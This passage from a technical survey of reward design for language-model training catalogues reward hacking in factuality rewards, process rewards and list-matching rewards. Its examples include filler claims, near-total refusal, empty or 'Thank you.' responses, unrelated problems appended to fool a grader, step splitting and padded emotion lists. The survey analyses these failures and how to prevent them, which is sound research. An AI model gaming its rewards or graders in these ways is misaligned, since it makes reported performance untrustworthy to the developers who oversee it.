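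Rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed in this experiment, although the paper warns that it can. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because of the 1 in the reward's denominator.

The detail term also seems too small to explain everything that changed when it was added. With $\lambda = 0.01$, answers gained eight supported claims on average. But at 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds about 0.0064 through the precision term and only 0.0003, about twenty times less, through the detail term. Chen and colleagues give no error ranges, so part of the gap may be chance. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the detail term adds about half as much per claim as the precision term, which makes the jump to 44.2 supported claims easier to explain.

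The same problem can appear without online reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. They ranked the answers by precision and paired only answers of similar length. Precision rose to 67.8%, almost matching their main model, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

Rewarding the number of claims doesn't always make answers worse. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at Baidu and compared it with the same model before this training on LongFact, one of the benchmarks Meta used. With a reward for precision alone, the trained model won 29.6% of the comparisons. When they also rewarded the number of claims, it won 70.3%, and precision fell only from 78.0% to 75.7%.

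The starting model averaged roughly 26 supported facts per answer against a target of 64, so it may have had more relevant facts to add. Li and colleagues also told their judge to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which probably made it more tolerant of extra facts than Meta's judge. A reward for detail can therefore improve answers that lack it, but neither experiment shows when extra facts stop being useful.

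### An independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO. They began with each method's own setup, as far as the published code and data allowed.

| Method | What it rewards | Result in its own setup |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision, through preference pairs | Factuality gain reproduced, but helpfulness win rate was 37.7% against a published 51.2% |
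| FactAlign | Precision combined with a count of supported facts capped at 100 | Released model improved on its starting point, but a retrained smaller model got worse |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers and, to a lesser degree, refusals | Released model's accuracy gain reproduced, but it refused most questions |
| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two benchmarks, and supported claims fell |
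| FAITH | Answers or refusals that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Gains reproduced on two of four datasets and were smaller on average |

They then used each of the five methods to train the model that Meta had used, and ran the same tests. No method substantially improved the model. FactGRPO's only statistically significant gain was 1.7 points on biographies, in a score that combined precision with the number of relevant facts. The gain was no longer significant when they raised the number of facts expected in a full answer from 20 to 23.

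For every method that still wrote long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained filler claims. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims, as expected from its formula. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him, described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The response's precision term was 0.93, which requires at least 13 supported claims. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

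These examples come from a first run that lacked the relevance term. The term could have added at most 0.1 to a better answer, too little to close the gap between 0.93 and the score of an honest answer with many errors. Amatya and colleagues repeated the run with the full reward and found no measurable benefit. In Meta's experiments, however, the trained model lost to the original model without the relevance term and beat it with the term.

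### How much the reproduction counts against Meta's result

The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training. Amatya and colleagues also trained a rank-32 adapter, a small set of added parameters, whereas Meta updated the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. That is too little learning to test whether the full method works or whether a relevance term prevents hacking. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence only for a tenth of the training budget.

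The short run of reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole difference, because part of it appeared before reinforcement learning began. Supervised fine-tuning raised precision at Meta by about ten points on each of the two benchmarks that both teams used. In the reproduction, the same stage with Meta's released examples changed precision by 0.2 points or less. The teams' tests also differed. The untrained model scored 25.9% on Meta's biographies and about 35% in the reproduction, which used more biographies. Differences in testing or fine-tuning may explain why the reproduction lacked the ten-point gain.

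The reproduction gives stronger evidence that the reward favours filler than that training produces it. FactGRPO wrote filler in 36% of its biographies, at the bottom of the range for methods that give long answers. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the biographies, the untrained model lost 6.8 points of precision and FactGRPO lost 4.1. On general factual questions, FactGRPO lost 15.3 points and the untrained model lost 12.7. If a model already pads its answers, the reward favours that padding, but this run was too short to show how much training would increase it. Meta's comparison of reward versions gives better evidence on that point, because the win rate fell after full training with the less restrictive rewards.

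The share of responses with filler is also probably an overestimate. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant and removed them. Among the removed claims on which the two human annotators agreed with each other, they agreed with the model's decision only 55% of the time. They agreed with its decision to keep a claim 99% of the time.

In Meta's study, Chen and colleagues had no humans check the answers and used VeriScore as the main measure of factuality in both training and testing. They ran it with a different language model at each stage, which makes it less likely that their model just learned to satisfy one particular checker. But both versions credit irrelevant claims, so filler may explain part of the rise in precision, even in the best model. That model's win rate of 54.4% suggests that its answers were about as helpful as before. Filler also doesn't easily explain why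 unsupported claims fell by half, since adding true statements doesn't remove false ones.

### Paying a model to abstain

A model that doesn't know an answer can also avoid errors by declining to give one. KnowRL encourages this by awarding 2 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for trying is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

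A refusal always earns a reward of 1, so answering has a higher expected reward only when $p$, the probability of a correct answer, is above two thirds. A model that would be right 60% of the time would earn more by refusing every question. This calculation leaves out the partial credit that KnowRL gives for facts in the model's reasoning after a wrong answer.

In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, refusals reached 97% to 100% by the last fifth of training. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times higher than the paper's, or skipped an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning. With that stage and the lower learning rate, the model refused about 0.2% of the time under the same reward. The reward encouraged constant refusal, but the model's starting point and the learning rate affected whether it learned to refuse constantly. Similarly, Khalifa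 and colleagues found that only some models learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles, although the same exploit was available to all of them.

The released KnowRL model shows how refusals can distort an accuracy score that leaves out refused questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the model's refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy on the questions it answered still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published gain.

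Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. The same figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, and many users would accept seven fewer correct answers in exchange. A model that is right 2% of the time should usually refuse to answer. The reported accuracy does not show that trade-off. However, the two-thirds threshold would make even a much better model refuse questions it could probably answer. A reward of 0 for refusing would lower the threshold to one third.

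By contrast, FAITH almost never refused, but when Amatya and colleagues asked for biographies, the average answer length fell from 274 words to 3. These answers had the highest precision of any method, 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each. The paper's main text attributes the short answers to both the reward and the supervised fine-tuning. The appendix argues more convincingly that fine-tuning was responsible, since the examples were short quiz answers and the length had already dropped to three words before reinforcement learning began. Training with the reward then failed to make the answers longer again.

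Precision alone gives such an answer the same score as a full and accurate biography. Under Meta's formula, a single correct claim earns at most 0.5 from the precision term. Amatya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates along with any factuality score.

### Making filler worth less

The simplest change to Meta's reward would be a larger weight on relevance. In the example with eight supported claims out of ten, filler can add at most 0.273 to the precision term. With no detail term, a relevance weight of 0.3 would therefore make filler lower the total reward whenever the judge notices it. The reward would then depend more on the judge's own preferences. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained against a quality score learned to praise their own answers. Chen and colleagues don't report any relevance weight above 0.1.

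Another option is to remove filler before counting. *Core* (2024) identifies two ways to raise factual precision without being more informative: stating trivial truths and repeating or paraphrasing the safest facts. Its evaluation method therefore checks only claims that are informative and unique. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) applies a similar filter to answers based on supplied documents, where a model can also score well by copying from its sources. This filter checks each sentence against the question alone and removes those that are trivially true.

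Such a test should catch the claim that garden designers design gardens. It would probably miss a specific fact about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes, since the question doesn't imply it. Catching that fact requires judging each claim's relevance, and the human audit suggests that a language model doing this would also reject many relevant claims. Amatya and colleagues leave a reward that credits only relevant, supported claims to future work.

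*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, weights claims by their semantic density to make the reward less sensitive to redundancy. This addresses repetition more directly than it does new facts about the wrong subject.

A fixed cost per claim might seem to discourage filler too. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{T} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\epsilon$ is the cost. An answer that violates certain constraints gets −1 instead. The cost is there to stop the model from producing large numbers of doubtful claims, and it does make a claim unprofitable when its chance of being correct is below $\epsilon$. But a true filler claim still earns $1 - \epsilon$. With a cost of 0.5, the answer with eight correct claims out of ten earns 3, and ten filler claims raise that to 8. Because this reward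 is a sum and not a ratio, it favours filler more strongly than Meta's precision term does.

A pass-or-fail reward does not increase with each additional fact. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards an answer only if a check against retrieved documents finds no factual inconsistency. In the examples it presents, a model trained this way gave detailed guidance, while one trained on a VeriScore reward wrote more superficial, higher-level text. These few examples don't show how common the difference is. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as baselines and describes the pass-or-fail version as sparse but robust.

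Such a reward gives no credit for filler or for any other fact, and each additional claim is another chance to fail. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that strict rewards of this kind, which penalise unsupported content but not missing content, pushed models towards refusal and, in one model, sharply shortened answers early in training. Its remedy is to reward an answer for covering what the particular question calls for, as Li and colleagues do with lists of verified facts (see "Rewards for matching a list: labels, critiques and rubric criteria").

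## Rewards for each reasoning step: splitting, merging and repeating steps

A model has to state more facts to raise a count of facts. A count of reasoning steps is easier to change because the model decides where each step ends. It can spread a calculation over ten lines, write it in one, or repeat a line that scored well, without changing the mathematics.

### Three ways to combine step scores

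A reward based only on the final answer gives a solution with one late mistake the same score as one that is wrong throughout. A process reward model scores every step, so the training algorithm can use its scores to locate where a solution went wrong. The labels for training such a model are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most widely used set, PRM800K, required 800,000 human judgements of single steps to cover only 12,000 problems.

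The designers must then turn the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into a reward for the whole solution. They can use the sum, the average or the minimum:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

If each step scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the sum of the scores is a count-based reward and their average is a ratio reward.

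| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps that score 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same reasoning split into ten steps of 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Four correct steps and one wrong one | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The same, plus five trivial correct steps | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The same wrong solution as a single step, which the grader accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting each step in two doubles the sum of the step rewards but doesn't change their average when all steps score the same. Adding trivial steps makes a mistake count for less in the average, which can rise, for example, from 0.8 to 0.9. Neither trick raises the minimum, because the worst step's score stays the same.

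The last row shows the opposite trick, merging steps. A grader that would catch the error in a separate step may miss it inside a long one, and the solution then scores 1/1. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this. It also tends to favour short solutions, because leaving out a step can raise the minimum but never lower it.

### Clipped and differenced scores

Repeated steps were an early obstacle to training on process rewards. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model could earn an excessively high total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. The paper proposes two changes to the scores, called Clip and Delta.

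Clip sets an upper limit $\eta$ on the score and pays nothing for reaching it:

$$r_i' = \min(r_i - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a limit of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. Ten steps that score above the limit therefore earn the same total as five. With a suitable limit, most steps earn 0 and only poor ones lower the total.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. If four steps score $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the differences $a-b$, $b-c$ and $c-d$ add up to $a-d$ because the middle scores cancel. Repeating a step that scores 0.9 adds a difference of zero.

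In the paper's tests on synthetic solutions, both changes limited the total that a solution could earn, and designers can use them together. Under Clip, no step can earn more than 0, so a solution with no steps earns the maximum. Training therefore needs another reward, such as one for a correct final answer, to give the model a reason to work through the problem. Pan and colleagues describe a later approach that penalises length at each step, using a trained estimate of the grader's bias to set the penalties.

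### A model that plans but does not solve

Repetition is only one way to exploit a sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found another by looking at how the training algorithm credits each step. In standard reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own score and for all later ones. Researchers call this total the return:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

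The discount factor $\gamma$ can make distant scores count for less, but with $\gamma = 1$ they all count fully.

The example is a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several errors. The table gives each step's score, its return under the sum, and its return under a softened form of the minimum.

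| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The process reward model correctly gives the wrong steps negative scores. But when the step rewards are summed, the update makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely. A model that stopped after planning would earn 2.71, more than the 2.54 for attempting the problem. Cheng and colleagues saw models learn to do this, writing out their thinking without solving anything.

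They replaced the sum with the minimum because developers already used it for another purpose. When a model writes many solutions and a process reward model picks the best, it commonly ranks each solution by its worst step. In their method, PURE, the return is

$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) \text{ if } t \le w, \text{ and } G_t = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $w$ is the position of the worst step. Every step up to that point shares the blame for leading to it, and the steps after it get no credit or blame. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would have a return of −0.70, and steps 8 and 9 a return of 0.

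To avoid rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The weights are a softmax, a standard way of turning numbers into shares that add up to 1. The lowest score gets the largest share, which approaches 1 as the temperature $T$ falls towards zero. The table uses a temperature of 1, but the training runs used 0.1. At 0.1, the nine weighted scores add up to about −0.66, close to the true minimum.

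At the low temperature of 0.1, padding the flawed solution with five trivial steps that score 0.9 has almost no effect on the total. At a temperature of 1, the same padding would raise the total from −0.14 to about +0.06, giving the solution a positive return.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The runs that summed the scores collapsed at training step 25, even with some rewards for correct answers mixed in. By step 80, their average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The runs that used the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps.

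### One step, or none at all

The minimum delayed reward hacking, but in every run that relied on the process reward alone, the model eventually found another hack. In one run this happened at step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

By then the model was writing no solution, only an irrelevant remark such as "Thank you." or an empty response. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. A harmless opening remark contains no error that would lower its score, and with no further steps, nothing can lower the minimum step score. Cheng and colleagues consider this hack unavoidable with this kind of grader. They suggest that a grader that writes out its assessment might catch it, but leave that to future work.

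Cheng and colleagues traced a different hack, in which the model wrote one enormous step, to the baseline that turns rewards into advantages. One version of the baseline subtracted the other rollouts' average reward per step from the reward at every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6, a two-step solution keeps 0.4 and a six-step solution keeps nothing, so the model learns to write fewer steps. They avoided this bias by computing the baseline per token and scaling it by the maximum permitted length.

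The best results came from adding known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems, on which the model also received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model with the highest scores.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers, known for all problems | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Process reward only | 49.3% | 60.0% |
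| Process reward, plus correct answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | 82.5% |

AMC23, a set of competition problems, accounts for most of the lead in the last row. Its scores in these runs move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 questions, so the jump from 60.0% to 82.5% is nine more correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed reward beats rewarding correct answers alone by an average of 0.6 points. The five scores listed for the process reward alone average 48.3%, not 49.3%. They come from the best saved version of the model, so they don't reflect its later collapse. But the mixed reward had the highest average for all three models. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it led rewarding correct answers alone by 3.8 points, with gains on four of the five benchmarks.

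With process rewards, the models also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the accuracy that rewarding correct answers alone produced on one benchmark. A small number of known answers therefore seems enough to hold off the empty-response hack while keeping this speedup.

The mixed reward could still fail in another way. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and highly repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check. Each one reinforced its repetitions along with its correct answer, and within five updates accuracy had fallen sharply. The researchers tried giving such solutions a reward of 0, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed. (Repetition also appears when the reward depends on length; see "Rewards and limits on length".)

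### More steps under one ratio, fewer under another

Rahman and colleagues trained a process reward model that explains its view of each step in words, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no on the whole solution. They trained it without known answers by having a language model check each solution 16 times and using the majority opinion on each step as its label. They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 rollouts for each.

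They compared four rewards. The accuracy figures are averages over three benchmarks.

| Reward | How it uses the grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 1 for a yes on the whole solution, otherwise 0 | 41.13% |
| Step-augmented | Adds the share of correct steps to the final verdict | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | Uses the final verdict, but updates only the steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0% |
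| Global step reward | Combines the final verdict with a normalised score for each step | 41.19% |

The step-augmented reward is partly a ratio reward. With $k$ correct steps out of $n$ and a final verdict $y$ of 1 or 0, it is

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Under this reward, the number of reasoning steps kept rising. The model solved one problem in 19 reasoning steps after 80 training steps, and in 39 after 270 training steps. By then it had begun to spread simple additions over several lines.

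This probably added little to the reward. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps goes from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds about 0.011. But GRPO, as Rahman and colleagues use it, divides by the group's standard deviation. When all 16 solutions get the same verdict, their rewards differ only through the share of correct steps, so the division turns a difference of a hundredth into an advantage of normal size. Prime Intellect's hidden word spread fastest under similar conditions, when every response got the same score on the visible task.

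Selective advantage led to even greater growth, although its reward contains no ratio. It keeps a positive advantage only on steps that the grader marks correct, and a negative one only on steps it marks incorrect. Rahman and colleagues attribute the growth to the grader, which had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. The rule itself may also contribute, because a step marked correct never has a negative advantage, so the model isn't penalized for adding easy steps. The growth occurred without a penalty on steps, so the version that reached 44.0% presumably had one.

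The global step reward had the opposite effect. In a solution with $K$ steps, each correct step earns $1/K$ and each incorrect step earns $-1/K$. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to put its entire solution in one step, which earned the full reward of 1 when correct.

The bias towards fewer steps comes from subtracting the average over all steps in the group. Dividing by $K$ alone would not cause it, since five correct steps of 0.2 add up to 1, the same as a single correct step. Suppose three rollouts have five correct steps each and a fourth has one. The 16 steps average 0.25, so after the subtraction the single step scores 0.75, while each of the others scores −0.05, for a total of −0.25 per five-step solution. The update therefore favours the single-step solution, although all four are perfect. The step-level baseline that Cheng and colleagues rejected had the same flaw.

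### A single verdict instead of a count

The final-verdict reward doesn't count reasoning steps, so splitting and merging them cannot raise it directly. The model still learned to hack the first version of this reward by attempting the given problem and then appending an unrelated one that it could solve. The grader accepted the whole response because of the appended solution. When trained on either of the two graders that check steps, the model reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while its accuracy on the benchmarks dropped to nearly zero.

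Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format checks. A response earned 0 unless it had exactly one answer section and one marked final answer, with nothing after it. With these checks, training on the final-verdict reward gave an average score of 47.4% over six benchmarks, against 43.9% for training on a reward based on known correct answers. The lead is fairly solid, since it appears on all six benchmarks and is about as large (45.2% against 41.4%) when each score is an average over 16 sampled answers.

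The grader's work on individual steps still improved its verdict. In the three-benchmark comparison, a grader that gave only a verdict led to 33.53% accuracy, and one that marked the steps without explaining its marks led to 34.0%. Adding written explanations raised accuracy to 41.13%.

It is less clear whether rewarding steps directly adds anything. Selective advantage scored about three points higher than the final-verdict reward in that comparison. But in the paper's main results, the final-verdict reward averages 45.1% on the same three benchmarks and selective advantage averages 44.0%.

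### Credit up to the first mistake

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to find only the first mistake in each failed solution, on the grounds that whatever follows a mistake rests on a false premise. The tokens before the mistake then get a higher advantage than the ones after it.

This creates an obvious opening for padding. If valid reasoning before a mistake earns credit, a model could write more of it and put off the difficult part. Han and colleagues work out when that would pay. GRPO gives each token of a correct solution an advantage $A_{\text{cor}}$ and each token of a failed one a negative advantage $A_{\text{inc}}$. Cliff changes these to:

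| Part of the solution | Advantage per token |
|---|---|
| Any token of a correct solution | $A_{\text{cor}} - b$ |
| Failed solution, before the first mistake | $\lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b$ |
| Failed solution, from the first mistake onwards | $A_{\text{inc}} - b$ |

The designers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much credit the valid part gets, and $b$ makes the average over all tokens zero. Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out this kind of hacking. A correct solution must always have a higher total advantage than a failed one, and a failed solution must not be able to raise its total by lengthening its valid part. The second condition requires

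$$\lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b \le 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda \le \frac{b}{A_{\text{cor}}}$$

Suppose there are two correct and two failed solutions, each 100 tokens long, with the mistake halfway through each failed one. Then $A_{\text{cor}}$ is 1 and $A_{\text{inc}}$ is −1. If $\lambda$ is 1, $b$ is 0.5, and each token before a mistake has an advantage of +0.5, the same as a token in a correct solution. If $\lambda$ is 0, $b$ is 0.25, and each token before a mistake has an advantage of −0.25, so adding valid text there lowers the total advantage. Tokens after a mistake are still much worse, at −1.25 each.

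The first condition holds if $\lambda$ is smaller than the average length of a correct solution divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in their runs. The second condition is stricter, and because $b$ was only about 0.05, they set $\lambda$ to 0.

This analysis assumes $b$ is positive. When correct solutions are much shorter than failed ones, $b$ can be negative, which gives valid tokens a slightly positive advantage even when $\lambda = 0$. But in such groups, the update as a whole favours shorter responses.

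Han and colleagues tested three values of $\lambda$ on a model with four billion parameters, and measured average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with correct answers only | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0$ | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 1$ | 63.98% | 1,959 |

Answers grew much longer when $\lambda$ was 1, as the analysis predicts, and accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with $\lambda$ at 0. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 also breaks the second condition, but answers were no longer than with $\lambda$ at 0. Han and colleagues say that training can work without the second condition, because a longer valid part may be real progress towards the answer. The teacher judges whether the added text is progress or padding, so they instruct it to treat repetition and incoherent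 text as mistakes.

Cliff also treats any response that reaches the length limit as wrong from the first token. Otherwise, a teacher might find no error in a long, unfinished solution and credit all of it.

The method depends on the teacher roughly locating the first mistake. Given a correct reference solution, three teachers judged 91% to 93% of 100 test solutions correctly and placed the first mistake, on average, between 1.2 and 3.8 sentences from where human experts put it. Cliff normally relies on a teacher only for problems that the teacher has solved correctly itself. When Han and colleagues dropped this requirement, the two weaker teachers became less useful, and in two of the four runs with these teachers, the trained model did no better than with plain GRPO.

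### Milestones and a penalty for loops

Designers who know a problem well can name the steps that matter in advance, so the model's output no longer determines what counts as a step. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this for one competition problem, in which the solver must count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. They defined five milestones and used a 32-billion-parameter model to check which ones a solution had reached.

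The milestones earn 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Clay and colleagues chose rising amounts because equal ones might teach the model to stop after a few easy steps and collect the partial credit. A correct answer earns 1. They subtract 0.3 from any solution that repeats steps without reaching the correct answer, since models often repeat early steps to collect partial credit. A solution without a properly marked answer loses 0.5. The 0.3 penalty for repetition exceeds the 0.20 that the first three milestones are worth together, and the total cannot fall below 0, so a solution that loops through those milestones earns nothing.

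Each milestone counts only once, which already limits what the model can gain by repeating steps. The penalty is a second safeguard, and Clay and colleagues did not test it separately. After training on this one problem with the full reward, the model solved it in 92.2% of attempts, compared with 10.2% when only a correct answer earned a reward and 3.92% before training. But few designers could write such a list of milestones for thousands of problems, and partial credit for each test that a program passes has its own difficulties (see "Rewards for passing tests and other pass marks").

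A milestone reward can also give substantial credit to a model that never reaches the correct answer. Clay and colleagues first trained one version of the model to avoid the correct solution. After training on the milestone reward, it still never gave the correct answer in testing, but its average reward had risen to about 0.6, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement. All five milestones together are worth 0.6, and the reward gives the same amount for a particular near miss, answering 118 instead of 117. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps.

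### Withdrawing the step reward during training

Process rewards can lead to excess even when the formula adds nothing for extra steps. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. It works in turns, in which it can view footage, run tools and finally submit an edit. Each turn's advantage is

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{process}}$$

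where the outcome part depends on the submitted edit. The process part compares a language model's score for the turn with its scores for the same turn number in other rollouts. It does not add up scores over the episode, so a longer episode has no higher total by default.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising during the 50 updates, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often used up its budget before it submitted anything.

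| | Outcome reward only | Process reward, fixed weight | Process reward, decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per task | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Score on the longest kind of task | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

For the last column, Zhao and colleagues kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten, and finished training with the outcome reward alone. The agent kept some of the habits the process reward had encouraged, such as looking at more footage, but now usually completed its work.

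The improvement over the outcome reward came almost entirely from the longest type of task, in which the agent adds sound and transitions to a rough edit. On the three shorter types, the average score was 0.568 with the decaying weight and 0.559 with the outcome reward alone, a difference too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long tasks benefit because attempts at them contain both good and bad turns, and an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. In the untrained model's attempts at the longest type, their judge rated 17% of turns positive and 36% negative.

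The researchers chose when to lower the weight on the process reward after seeing the fixed-weight run fail. A developer with a new task would need an outcome measure reliable enough to show when the process reward has stopped helping, and might have to let a training run fail to find that point.

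## Rewards for matching a list: labels, critiques and rubric criteria

Many rewards use a list fixed before training, like the milestones that Clay and colleagues wrote for one mathematics problem. The list may contain the labels a person gave a video clip, the faults a reviewer found in an answer, or the criteria of a marking scheme. The grader checks how much of the list the output matches. Unlike a reward for supported facts, this kind of reward gives no credit for true but irrelevant statements, because material outside the list earns nothing. But a model can still guess what is on the list, or write to match the items if it knows them.

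When such a reward fails in a way that a perfect grader would have prevented, the model has exploited the grader's mistakes. Otherwise, the problem is what the formula counts or what the list leaves out.

### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose the list has $h$ items, the model's output has $m$ items, and $k$ of them match. Three measures are common:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{k}{h} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{k}{m} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+h}$$

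Recall is the share of the list that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's items that are on the list. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. For example, a person might label a clip with four emotions, and three models might answer as follows.

| Answer | Words listed | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
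| Everything plausible | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Only the safest word | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Recall ranks the list of 20 words first. Its denominator doesn't depend on the output, so it is a capped count of matches, and wrong guesses don't lower the score. Any guess with some chance of matching therefore raises the expected reward. Precision doesn't penalize omissions, so it ranks the single word first.

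F1 ranks the careful answer first but doesn't eliminate guessing. If an extra item matches with probability $p$, adding it raises the expected F1 whenever

$$p > \frac{k}{m+h} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For the careful answer, the break-even chance is 37.5%, so a fifth word can be worth adding even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. The worse the current answer, the lower the break-even chance.

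### Emotion words that cost nothing

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips without limiting it to a fixed set of words. They first used supervised training on about 31,000 clips, then GRPO on 1,000 clips with human labels. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words even though the main reward was an F1 score.

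The cause was how the grader handled synonyms. A model that answers "joyful" when the label is "happy" deserves credit, so the grader merges words before it counts them. It reduces "happier" to "happy" and replaces synonyms with a single word. It then replaces each specific emotion with its core category, using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around a few core ones. It does this with five wheels and averages the five F1 scores.

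After merging, "happy, joyful, cheerful" counts as one item, so the extra words don't lower precision. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms leave the score unchanged while more words increase the chance of matching a label. A near-synonym that the grader doesn't merge with a word already listed may match another label. A word from a new and wrong category does lower precision, but the break-even rule still favours adding fairly doubtful words.

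The reward is flawed because it counts categories, while a reader has to read all the words. A better grader would not have helped. The merging worked as its designers intended, and a grader that recognised even more synonyms would have let the model add more words without penalty.

### Three penalties on length

Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty that counts the words themselves. If the answer has $a$ words and the person gave $h$ labels, the penalty is 1 as long as $a \le h$. Beyond that, they tried three versions:

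$$P_1 = \frac{1}{a-h+1} \qquad P_2 = \frac{h}{a} \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log h}{\log a}$$

The next table shows what each does to an answer that gives six words for three labels, and the trained model's score on a test set of 532 clips.

| Penalty | Multiplier, six words for three labels | Score, single run | Score, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Not reported |
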